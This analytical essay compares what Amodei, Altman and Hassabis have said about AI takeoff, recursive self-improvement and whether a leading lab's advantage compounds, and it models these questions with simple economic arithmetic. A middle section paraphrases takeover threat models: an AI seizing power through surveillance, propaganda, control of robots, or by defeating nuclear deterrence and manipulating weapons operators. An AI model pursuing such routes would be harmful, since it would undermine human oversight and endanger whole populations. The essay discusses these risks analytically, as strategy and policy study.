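In February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on these lags in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion when a model can't do the job. He argued that an AI ought to be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one that works well as often as it likes.

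Amodei replied by describing two fast curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Individual developers and small start-ups adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before large companies did. In a large company, lawyers must approve the tool, the security team must check it, and someone must explain to managers two levels down why it is worth the money and how 3,000 developers will start using it.

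Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was about 90% sure it would arrive within ten. He was less certain how soon it would earn trillions of dollars. He thought this might take one or two years, and was sceptical that it could take as long as five. He found it hard to imagine that the industry's total revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030.

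Patel then asked why Anthropic was not buying every chip it could get if it expected a country of geniuses so soon.

Amodei answered that a lab has to order its compute a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. He had therefore bought enough compute to do well if demand was strong, but less than he would need if growth stayed tenfold.

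Amodei's forecast about diffusion limits how far his own lab can pull ahead. Even a lab that is certain of its technology can't safely spend money that its customers won't start paying until two years later. A lab owned by a very rich company or a state could take that risk more easily. If diffusion is slow, the lead may therefore go to the lab that can wait longest for revenue, which need not be the one with the best AI.

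Patel objected that a lab could set its geniuses to work on AI research while it waited for customers. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more benefit than $300 billion of compute. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it.

His own figures from a year earlier suggest that the gain could be large. In the DeepSeek essay, he imagined a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks after $1 million of training, 40% after $10 million and 60% after $100 million. Each tenfold step in spending adds 20 percentage points, and he thought one step might separate an undergraduate from someone with a PhD. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is about half a step on that scale. A lab that believed a lead compounds might well want that gain. The risk of bankruptcy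 is a better argument against the extra spending, since a bankrupt lab can't keep any lead.

The same scale explains why he expected labs to make a profit instead of putting everything into research. In his simple example, a lab spends half its compute on research and half on serving customers. Raising the research share to 70% would give it 1.4 times as much research compute, which adds about three percentage points on his 2025 scale. The lab might gain more by hiring good engineers or serving more customers.

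### Three or four companies

Patel also raised the best evidence at the time against a compounding lead, which was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept overtaking one another every few months. If AI was already speeding up AI research, the lab with the best coding model should have been extending its lead.

Amodei replied that the advantage was real but had been too small to notice. He estimated that coding models were making Anthropic's work about 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He expected the speedup to keep snowballing, and called the process a "soft takeoff" with smooth but fairly steep curves.

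A lab that works 20% faster with AI than without it gains about two and a half months a year on a rival that gets no help from AI. At 5% it gains less than three weeks, which a single late release would hide. But rivals do get help, as Amodei acknowledged when he noted that several companies had coding models and that Anthropic could not fully prevent others from using Claude. If the rival's own tools make it 15% faster, a leader that is 20% faster gains only about half a month a year. On Amodei's figures, nobody should have expected to see a widening gap by early 2026, so the labs' changes in rank neither refute nor support the snowball.

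Amodei said he did not expect AI to become a monopoly. Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new user makes the network more useful to the others. He compared AI to cloud computing, where entry takes so much money and skill that only a few firms compete, and he expected "three, maybe four" in AI. He thought AI companies would be less alike than cloud companies because their models differ in style and what they do well.

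He referred to the Cournot equilibrium, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, which describes a market where a few firms each decide how much to produce. In the simplest version, *n* identical firms face a straight-line demand curve, and the price settles above cost by

(*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1),

where *a* is the most that any buyer would pay and *c* is the cost of serving one more customer. A monopolist takes half of the difference between *a* and *c*. With three firms the margin is a quarter of it, and with four a fifth, so competition lowers profits without removing them.

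*The Adolescence of Technology* gives a similar picture. To show how large an AI company could become, Amodei imagined one that supplied labour at a fifth of the human price, held a quarter of a market worth $60 trillion a year, and so earned $3 trillion a year. A quarter of the market leaves room for three other companies of the same size.

The Cournot model assumes that the firms' costs stay fixed, but a compounding lead would change them. If one lab's AI made its research ever faster, the lab could offer a better model for less each year, and the others might not be able to keep up. Amodei himself raised the automation of AI research, but as a reason there might be more competitors. If AI models could build AI models, the skill needed to enter the market might spread through the whole economy until no company had any protection from rivals. He placed this far beyond the arrival of the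 country of geniuses and admitted that he didn't know what would happen then.

### The strongest pair

Amodei's January warning of a runaway advantage and his February forecast of three or four companies are the passages that come closest to contradicting each other. Both are about the gap between developers of powerful AI, and he made them only weeks apart, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind.

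The two statements are only partly comparable, because Amodei was talking about countries in January and companies in February. Four American labs could stay level with one another while all of them pulled away from China, and the DeepSeek essay had described a world much like that, with several companies in the leading country. But if AI that builds AI would let the United States pull away from China, the same mechanism could let one American lab pull away from the others.

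Chips could explain the difference. The leading American labs can all buy them in large numbers, and Amodei wants to stop China from doing so. Two labs with similar chips and models would speed up together, while a country without chips would fall behind. This explanation fits what he wrote, but it makes the lead depend more on chips than on self-improvement. It would also fail if one lab learned to automate its research a year before the others. At ten times the normal speed, that lab would do ten years' work before the others began to catch up. High costs of entry, his reason for expecting only a few companies, would not prevent this.

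The two statements cover overlapping periods, since Amodei's small group of companies would still exist after the country of geniuses had arrived. In January he warned of a "risk" that the leader "may" be able to extend its lead, whereas in February he made a forecast, so the statements are compatible if he thought a runaway lead unlikely. He gave no odds for one, so it is unclear whether he did, but his forecast that the snowball would keep growing suggests that he took the possibility seriously.

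Most of his statements fit the reading that a few companies will leave everyone else behind, but that the ranking among those few could still change. That is also the most natural reading of the 2023 pitch deck.

### Whether the limits apply to dominance

If the physical world slows down a country of geniuses trying to cure cancer, it should also slow down one trying to rule, and for economic power it mostly does. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and AI raises growth in one to 15% a year, the middle of Amodei's range, while the other stays at 3%. The first would be twice as large as the second after a little over six years. That would be an extraordinary change, but other governments would have time to respond. In the interview with Patel, Amodei worried about a more uneven version, in which Silicon Valley and places connected to it grow by 50% a year while growth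 elsewhere hardly increases. A region growing that fast would double its size relative to a 3% economy in under two years.

Military power, unlike progress against disease, is relative, because an army needs only to be better than the one it faces. A technology can therefore win a war even if physical limits hold its speed-up to a factor of ten. If Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology also held for weapons research, two years with a country of geniuses would yield twenty years of progress, while a rival without one would make two. That eighteen-year gap is as long as the time between the canvas-covered biplanes of 1918 and the first flight of the Spitfire in 1936.

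Turning a design into an air force takes time, though. The Spitfire needed more than two years to get from its first flight to its first squadron. Drones need factories, batteries and metal, which are part of the slow outside world described in the 2024 essay. Amodei answered part of this objection. He wrote that AI without a body could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, speed up the development of new ones, or pay people to act for it. He also doubted that physical presence is necessary, since people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. Cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda need little new hardware, and he thought surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country.

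One of Amodei's five limits, the constraint from laws and people's wishes, may disappear altogether for someone who is seizing power. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that this limit holds back an aligned AI, meaning one that respects what people want, because it would not want to break or harm anything. He left unaligned AI for a discussion of risks. Someone who is seizing power doesn't wait for a regulator's approval or ask patients for consent. His forecast for medicine and his warning about conquest therefore depend on different conditions and don't contradict each other.

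The other limits remain, and they matter most for nuclear weapons, the hardest military problem. A country with a few surviving missile submarines can threaten devastating retaliation however good its enemy's drones are. Amodei was "not totally sure" that this would deter a country of geniuses, which might find the submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He acknowledged that all of this might be infeasible, but thought the stakes too high to count on that. He argued that other defences, such as using drones against drones, would work only for a country with comparable AI.

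Amodei's reasoning about biology counts against his doubts about nuclear deterrence. He doubted that anyone could get a century of progress in one year because too much would have to go right the first time, and because researchers have to repeat some experiments to learn what they can't deduce. An attacker can't rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces under real conditions, and would have to find every submarine on the first attempt. By the same reasoning, that should be one of the last things intelligence alone can do. Even a small chance of such a disaster justifies his warning about deterrence. But the "fairly good shot" at taking over the world implies much better odds, and would require either a way past the submarines or a route to power that never gives anyone a reason to launch. He suggested surveillance and propaganda as such routes, but did not estimate how long they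 would take, although he had given an estimate for a cure for cancer.

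## Altman and Hassabis on gradual change and rival AGI projects, 2025 to mid-2026

Altman and Hassabis said less than Amodei about who would stay ahead. In 2025 Altman wrote that AI research would accelerate while ordinary life changed smoothly. That June, an interviewer asked Hassabis directly about runaway leads. Hassabis first addressed that question, then moved on to a different one.

### The arithmetic of *Three Observations*

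Early in 2025 Altman said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years before, but he did not say how likely he thought it was. In February he published *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), a short essay on the economics of AI. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential".

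Altman used these observations to explain why investment would keep growing. They also have consequences for rivalry, which he did not draw. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, the gap between two labs with resources *R*₁ and *R*₂ is

log *R*₁ − log *R*₂ = log (*R*₁/*R*₂).

A lab with ten times its rival's resources stays ahead by the same amount if both budgets grow tenfold. The lead grows only if the ratio between the budgets grows. As costs fall, the lab with less money can reach the same level later. If training costs fall tenfold a year, as Altman said the cost of use does, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches any given level a year later, and a lab with a third of it about six months later. At the fortyfold yearly fall given in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the lab with a tenth of the budget would be about seven and a half months behind.

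The claim about value, by contrast, suggests that a lead could compound. "Super-exponential" means that equal steps in intelligence multiply value by larger and larger factors. Suppose one step doubles a model's value, the next triples it and the one after that quadruples it. A lab that stays one step ahead then has a model worth twice as much as its rival's, then three times as much, then four. If its revenue rises with that value, it can outspend the rival by a growing ratio and widen its lead.

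Altman expected most of the gains from AI to go to people other than its developers. He compared AI to the transistor, whose makers did not keep most of the gains even though it spread into almost every part of the economy. If AI's customers keep most of its value, the leading lab's budget won't necessarily outgrow its rivals'. In a list of business advice from December 2023, Altman had told founders to build a company "that gets a compounding advantage with scale", but he did not claim that advantage for OpenAI in *Three Observations*.

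The gradualist passages in that essay cover a shorter period than they seem to. Altman wrote, "The world will not change all at once; it never does," and predicted that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024. That one-year forecast is compatible with almost any forecast for the decade. For 2035, he imagined that anyone should be able to direct as much intellectual capacity as everyone on Earth had in 2025.

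### A takeoff that feels smooth

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He used "takeoff" for progress towards AGI as well as for what follows it, since he also wrote that humanity was only "close to" building superintelligence. Scientists were telling him that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and he thought the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research itself. Because people were still doing that research, with AI's help, he called the process "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

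He then considered a more developed form of this process, in which a lab could do ten years of research in one year, or in one month, and would progress at a very different rate. He also described feedback loops outside research. Revenue from AI was already paying for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots might then mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots and more chip plants.

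Yet Altman expected living through all this to feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that technological progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but "it's one smooth curve". Exponential growth does look steep ahead from every point on the curve, because something that doubles every year will add about as much in the coming year as in all the previous years together.

However, a takeoff can be fast even if its curve is smooth. Something that doubles every week follows a smooth curve. If a lab that took ten years to do a decade of research could do it in a month, it would be 120 times faster, so the doubling time itself would be much shorter.

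Altman's main evidence was that people got used to ChatGPT quickly, even though someone in 2020 would have found a description of 2025 hard to believe. This is good evidence about how people adapt to new tools, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most AI research, because people did nearly all of that research between 2020 and 2025.

The two halves of the essay are consistent, since one concerns research and the other concerns how people will experience the results. But Altman had less reason than Amodei to separate the two. Amodei expected slow experiments and institutions to delay change in the outside world, whereas Altman expected robots to remove some of the physical delays. In Altman's account, it is mostly human nature that stays constant. People in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, he wrote, even if "whole classes of jobs" disappear, a forecast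 that could hold at almost any speed of economic upheaval.

Altman expressed only a preference about the gap between labs. He hoped that once researchers had solved alignment, superintelligence would be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

### Dates for an automated researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the automated researcher would handle entire research projects on its own.

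Nine days later OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*. The company judged that existing systems were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and was "pretty confident" that AI would make significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond. It still expected day-to-day life to feel "surprisingly constant", because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

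The same post contrasts two views of AI. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that will spread like the printing press or the internet, leaving society time to adapt. In the second, superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI applied the first view to roughly today's level of AI and called for governments to work together more closely if the second turned out to be right. Its forecast that daily life would stay constant covered only "the next few years", so it does not show which view the company held about the period after that.

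In December OpenAI launched an alignment research blog with a post called *Hello World*. The post described the company's work as learning to develop AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement", and repeated the passage about slowing the field. Within a few months of Altman's essay describing self-improvement as larval, OpenAI said it was preparing to build AI capable of it.

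Altman's tone changed too. At a public event in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world was not prepared. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that he described progress inside the leading labs as faster and more disruptive than he had anticipated, and its pace as "stressful and anxiety-inducing". These remarks are hard to reconcile with the mood of *The Gentle Singularity*, but not with its forecasts, since research can alarm the person who runs the lab while most people's lives are still much the same.

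In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems. It added that it expected this to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). There is only such pressure if rivals think they can still catch up, so OpenAI was expecting self-improvement to begin among several competitors, although its forecast doesn't rule out one of them winning later.

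Six days after the proposal, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within the next few years". Their goal for March 2028 was now that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They also wrote that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) treated this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

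OpenAI had softened its wording but kept the goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal, and it kept the date of March 2028 for an automated researcher working under human supervision. The intern carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Fortune (2026) described the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The main difference is therefore that the researcher would choose what to work on, which OpenAI said people still controlled.

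### What became of the 2023 preference

Altman kept the gradual-release part of the 2023 preference. In January 2025 he wrote that the best way to make AI safe was to release it step by step and let society adapt. He gave this as a reason for launching products early and often in *Three Observations*. He ended *The Gentle Singularity* by wishing that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

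In September 2025 Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and justified it by what people could do with more AI, such as curing cancer or tutoring every student on Earth. He did not repeat the argument that an early AGI was safer because it would come with a smaller compute overhang. His remarks about fast takeoff had also become less hopeful. OpenAI still preferred gradual change in 2026, but its leaders gave fewer reasons to expect it.

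In 2023 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the only way he knew to solve alignment was to learn early and limit the number of situations that people must get right on the first attempt, as quoted in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*. A slow takeoff provides time for that. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki were arguing that people could make enough progress on alignment only if AI systems did much of the work alongside them. They wanted the automated researcher to speed up alignment research, and an international organisation that could slow frontier development if safety still fell behind.

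A system that can automate alignment research can probably also automate research on making models more capable, which is a problem for this plan. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it could not assume safety would keep pace, and that its reasons for automating research did not make rapid self-improvement "an outcome we should pursue". In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) explained that the company was working towards it anyway because he believed it was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He did not think that greatly accelerating the field was the right collective choice, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

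Pachocki's sentence about the frontier contains half of the claim that leads compound. It implies that a lab that does not automate its research will fall behind those that do, but not that the automating labs will pull away from one another.

### Hassabis and the chasm

In June 2025 WIRED published an interview in which Steven Levy asked Hassabis whether the first company to reach AGI would build ever bigger leads over the rest. Hassabis called this one of the unknowns. He said that in a "hard takeoff", where an AGI is extremely fast at writing future versions of itself, a slight lead could turn into "a chasm" within days. He guessed that the shift would be more incremental, because digital intelligence would take a while, perhaps a decade or more, to affect many things in the real world.

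Levy had asked about the gap between labs, and Hassabis's remark about the chasm addressed that gap. But his reason for expecting an incremental shift was about how fast AI changes the world outside the labs. Hospitals could take ten years to adopt a new kind of medicine whether one company or five could design it, so slow adoption is little evidence that rival labs will stay close.

Hassabis may have meant that self-improvement would be gradual, and mentioned the outside world as a further reason not to expect a sudden change. Or he may have thought that a lead matters only once it has effects outside the laboratory. Either reading would make his answer more coherent, but he didn't explain the connection. He said he did not know whether a lead would compound, and he guessed that the effects would be slow. The two statements are compatible, and neither is a forecast that the gap between labs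 will stay small.

Rohin Shah and other colleagues of his at DeepMind had drawn a similar distinction more carefully two months earlier, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). The paper lists "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind the lab's safety research, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly for a given increase in inputs such as compute and research effort. This assumption lets researchers test safety methods on somewhat weaker systems before they need them for stronger ones.

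Continuity in this sense says nothing about the calendar. Shah and colleagues also found it plausible that AI would automate research and development, which would produce more and better AI systems, which would automate still more research. If so, people might have very little time to notice and respond to problems, and AI might have to take on more of the safety work. Suppose that every doubling of research effort brings the same modest improvement. The first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the one after that three months, and so on. No single step is large, but the total time for all of them is

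1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years,

after which the model breaks down, since no real process can go on doubling in ever shorter intervals. DeepMind could therefore assume roughly continuous progress without forecasting a slow takeoff.

### One project or several

Hassabis had long hoped to avoid a contest between AGI projects. On DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he said he still thought the best path for the final few years before AGI was something like CERN, the European laboratory where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators. He imagined that once researchers had found safe designs, different people and countries could have their own AGIs.

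At other times Hassabis spoke of cooperation between separate organisations instead of a joint one. In a February 2025 interview reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said rules for AI had to be international because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". That spring, when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis named international standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI", which he thought might be five to ten years away.

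In calling for companies to cooperate in the final stage before AGI, Hassabis assumes, as OpenAI did in 2023, that more than one will be close. That is a reasonable assumption, but he didn't say how long they would stay about equally advanced. Nor did he explicitly forecast in these remarks that several labs would reach AGI at about the same time. A CERN for AI would be a single project, and the many AGIs he described in the podcast would come only after the dangerous stage.

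By May 2026, Hassabis spoke of the joint project mostly with regret. In a conversation at Stanford, published the following month (McDowell 2026), he said that with "a magic wand" he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, with the best scientists criticising one another's ideas. He said AGI might have arrived ten years later that way, but society could have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems the scientists spun off, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

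In 2023, Altman had wanted AGI to come early, whereas Hassabis would have accepted a long delay in exchange for more careful science. A joint project might have reduced the compute overhang that Altman feared from waiting, since companies build so many chips partly because they are racing. But chips made for other purposes would have kept improving.

Hassabis blamed the race on the surprising success of chatbots, which turned a scientific project into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. He thought the result was "the most ferocious competitive environment" the technology industry had ever seen, and that countries were competing too.

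### The foothills in 2026

Hassabis had made his remark about the foothills of the singularity that week, at Google's developer conference. At Stanford he said he meant the new era that AGI would bring, and that he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. He again said that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He thought this was probably an underestimate.

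He had also given WIRED an estimate of roughly a decade in 2025, when he used it to explain why he expected an incremental shift. In 2026 he presented that period as alarmingly short and told economists to start planning at once. Ten years is much longer than a takeoff lasting days, but much shorter than the time steam power took to spread.

Hassabis was more definite about self-improvement than before. "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," he said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, and he expected "clear gains in terms of speed of your research" along with risks. So far he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers much more productive but systems did not yet get better on their own. A year earlier he had told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was a few years away. He said AI could not yet lay out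 the structure of an operating system as well as the best programmers, and could not form interesting hypotheses.

He also thought that AI needed better memory and the ability to learn continually from experience, as people do. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". These are limits on the technology, unlike the slow clinical trials and cautious institutions that Amodei emphasised. If a lab solves continual learning, that limit disappears, and the lab may have a temporary advantage over its rivals.

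Every lab with a good coding agent can use soft self-improvement. If all the leading labs are pursuing the stronger kind, they may reach it at about the same time, which would keep the race close at first. But they may also reach it weeks or months apart, which would make Levy's question urgent.

### How a week can become a chasm

Several labs can automate their research without any of them falling behind in rank. Suppose two labs have equal chips and talent, and the follower repeats everything the leader did a week earlier. The follower gets no help from the leader, and each lab's AI speeds up only its own work. However fast they go, the leader stays one week ahead in calendar time.

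The gap in capability can grow enormously even if the follower stays one week behind. If the AI's capability doubles every eight weeks, a one-week lead makes the leader's AI about 9% more capable than the follower's, and the gap stays at 9% as long as the doubling time is constant. Suppose instead that each improvement speeds up the next, so that the first doubling takes eight weeks, the next four, then two, then one, and so on. The leader is again about 9% ahead after its first week. When it has completed four doublings, the follower has completed three, so the leader's AI is twice as capable. When the leader has completed ten, the follower has not quite completed four, and the leader's AI is about 65 times as capable.

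This is the chasm Hassabis described, and it depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. If AI research instead speeds up once and then holds a steady pace, rivals stay as close as before in relative terms. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the gap closes.

The chasm may also be brief. No lab can keep doubling forever with the same chips and the same physics. If the leader in the example hits a ceiling after ten doublings, the follower reaches the same ceiling a week later. Whether the lead lasts depends on what the leader can do in that week. It could attack the follower's computers or persuade a government to shut the follower down, but it could hardly build a new chip factory or win over most of the world's hospitals. Hassabis's remark about slow effects in the real world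 does bear on the gap between labs here, because the slower those effects are, the less the leader can gain from a brief chasm.

A lab that is behind might also catch up by using the leader's models. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill imagined that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill doubted that anyone had shown how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically, but he thought a lab would more likely plan to use its best models internally.

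Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the public could use nearly everything in the frontier labs after "a delay of just a few months". When progress is slow, a delay that short lets rivals stay close. But in the accelerating example, the leader completes all ten doublings in sixteen weeks, so a rival that waits four months for the leader's model gets it after the last doubling.

Several AGI projects and a compounding lead can therefore both exist in a few situations. The projects may reach AGI close together before one pulls away. A small group may pull away from everyone else while each member stays roughly the same amount of time behind the one ahead. Or a lead may grow in capability and then disappear because all the labs run into the same limits. But several projects cannot remain level if each improvement makes the next one come sooner without limit, and the leader keeps its methods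 to itself and can act on its advantage immediately.

### Why the lead matters for cooperation

At Stanford, Hassabis compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. A lab that takes longer to make its system safe gives an advantage to one that simply releases its own. Suppose two careful labs each get a payoff of 3, and two that rush each get 1. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the careful lab gets 0. Whatever the other does, each lab does better by rushing, so both rush and get 1 instead of 3.

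Cooperation becomes possible if the labs face the same choice again and again. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes for ever after. Staying careful pays if the weight that a lab gives to the next round, relative to the present one, is at least

(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff from rushing alone, *R* the payoff when both are careful and *P* the payoff when both rush. With the numbers above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If a compounding lead raises the payoff from rushing alone from 5 to 20, the required weight rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. And if the lab that rushes gets so far ahead that the other can never respond, there is no later round in which to punish it, and the argument for restraint fails.

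Both Hassabis and OpenAI wanted the labs to hold back together near the end. Their plans work best if leads stay small and everyone can see that. If the labs believe in the chasm, each has more reason to break an agreement when it matters most, even if the belief is wrong. Hassabis said in May 2026 that he was discussing safety measures with the leaders of other top labs, but he declined to tell Axios what they were. He also wanted governments to set rules that could change as quickly as the technology. An outside authority could make it less rewarding to rush ahead alone, which lowers *T* and lets labs cooperate even if they care less about the future.

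## Research since 2025 on whether computing limits reconcile the claims

A lab that automates its research still needs chips to test ideas. If chips are the main limit, extra automated researchers add little and leads grow slowly, so a lab leader can expect both automated research and gradual change without contradiction. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have tried to measure how much this limit slows research. Their estimates range from research that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips to research that soon slows.

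### How a lead grows

Suppose two labs each make their AI three times as capable every year, meaning that the old methods would need three times the compute to match the new AI. If one lab is half a year behind, the leader's AI is √3, or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower's. This ratio stays constant as long as both labs keep the same pace.

Now suppose the leader's own AI doubles its growth rate for one year. The leader fits two years of progress into that year and improves 9-fold, while the follower improves 3-fold. The ratio becomes

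√3 × 9/3 ≈ 5.2,

and the follower would need a year and a half at its own pace to reach the leader's position. The lead stays at a year and a half even if the leader then slows down to its old pace.

Leaks, staff who change employers and copying all shrink the gap. Suppose the leader starts half a year ahead and gains another year on the follower every year, but the follower learns enough at the end of each year to close half the gap. The lead after copying is then 0.75 years at the end of the first year and 0.875 at the end of the second, and it never exceeds one year. Copying can't limit the lead this way if the speed-up itself keeps growing. If the leader gains one year, then two, then four, the lead after copying is 0.75 years, then about 1.4, then 2.7.

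How fast followers catch up is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a high estimate. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later labs can match such models with less compute. A lead that comes from better methods is harder to close this way, because the leader has already found the easy efficiency gains.

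### Chips as a ceiling on research speed

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much a lab gets out of what it puts in. A common one is

R = [aCᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p),

where *R* is the speed of research, *C* is research compute, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and *a* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The number *p* determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With an elasticity of 2, a lab that sees researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

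An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research speed when compute is fixed. Let *a* be 0.5 and let *C* and *L* both start at 1, so that *R* is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, then *p* is −1 and the formula becomes

R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L).

As the lab adds AI researchers, 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero and *R* rises towards 2, so unlimited labour can at most double the speed of research. If the elasticity is 0.8, *p* is −0.25 and the ceiling on *R* is 0.5⁻⁴, or 16. If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

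| Elasticity | Research speed with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

The slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of less than 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 1,000 with 10,000 times the labour. A lab's experience with its first AI assistants is therefore a poor guide to what a million AI researchers would do.

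A ceiling also doesn't rule out a large lead. With an elasticity of 0.5, the leader can at most double its speed, as in the example of the two labs, and so gain at most one year of progress per year on a rival with the same number of chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, it could in principle gain up to fifteen years per year, even though chips would still limit its speed.

These figures apply to research on software, which is only part of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, used the same kind of formula to calculate how much faster researchers must work for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast. Training compute also contributes and keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If compute and labour matter equally and the elasticity is 1, research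 speed is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15 to 20%.

Tom Davidson examined the ceiling argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson showed that with *p* at −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. He quoted Epoch AI's objection that an acceleration can last only until compute runs short if compute and labour are complements,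 meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. Epoch added that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research.

The ceiling also depends on the year in which compute and labour are assumed to have mattered equally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. Suppose the two mattered equally at the start of that period instead of today. With *p* at −0.2, and compute growing 10,000 times as much as labour, researchers would by now be the scarce input. Under the same formula, unlimited AI labour could then speed up research about 20,000-fold instead of 30-fold.

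The lower ceiling could still hold if today's models need much larger experiments, so that a unit of compute supports less research than it used to. The results of the main attempt to measure the elasticity depend on whether this is true.

### Two readings of the labs' spending

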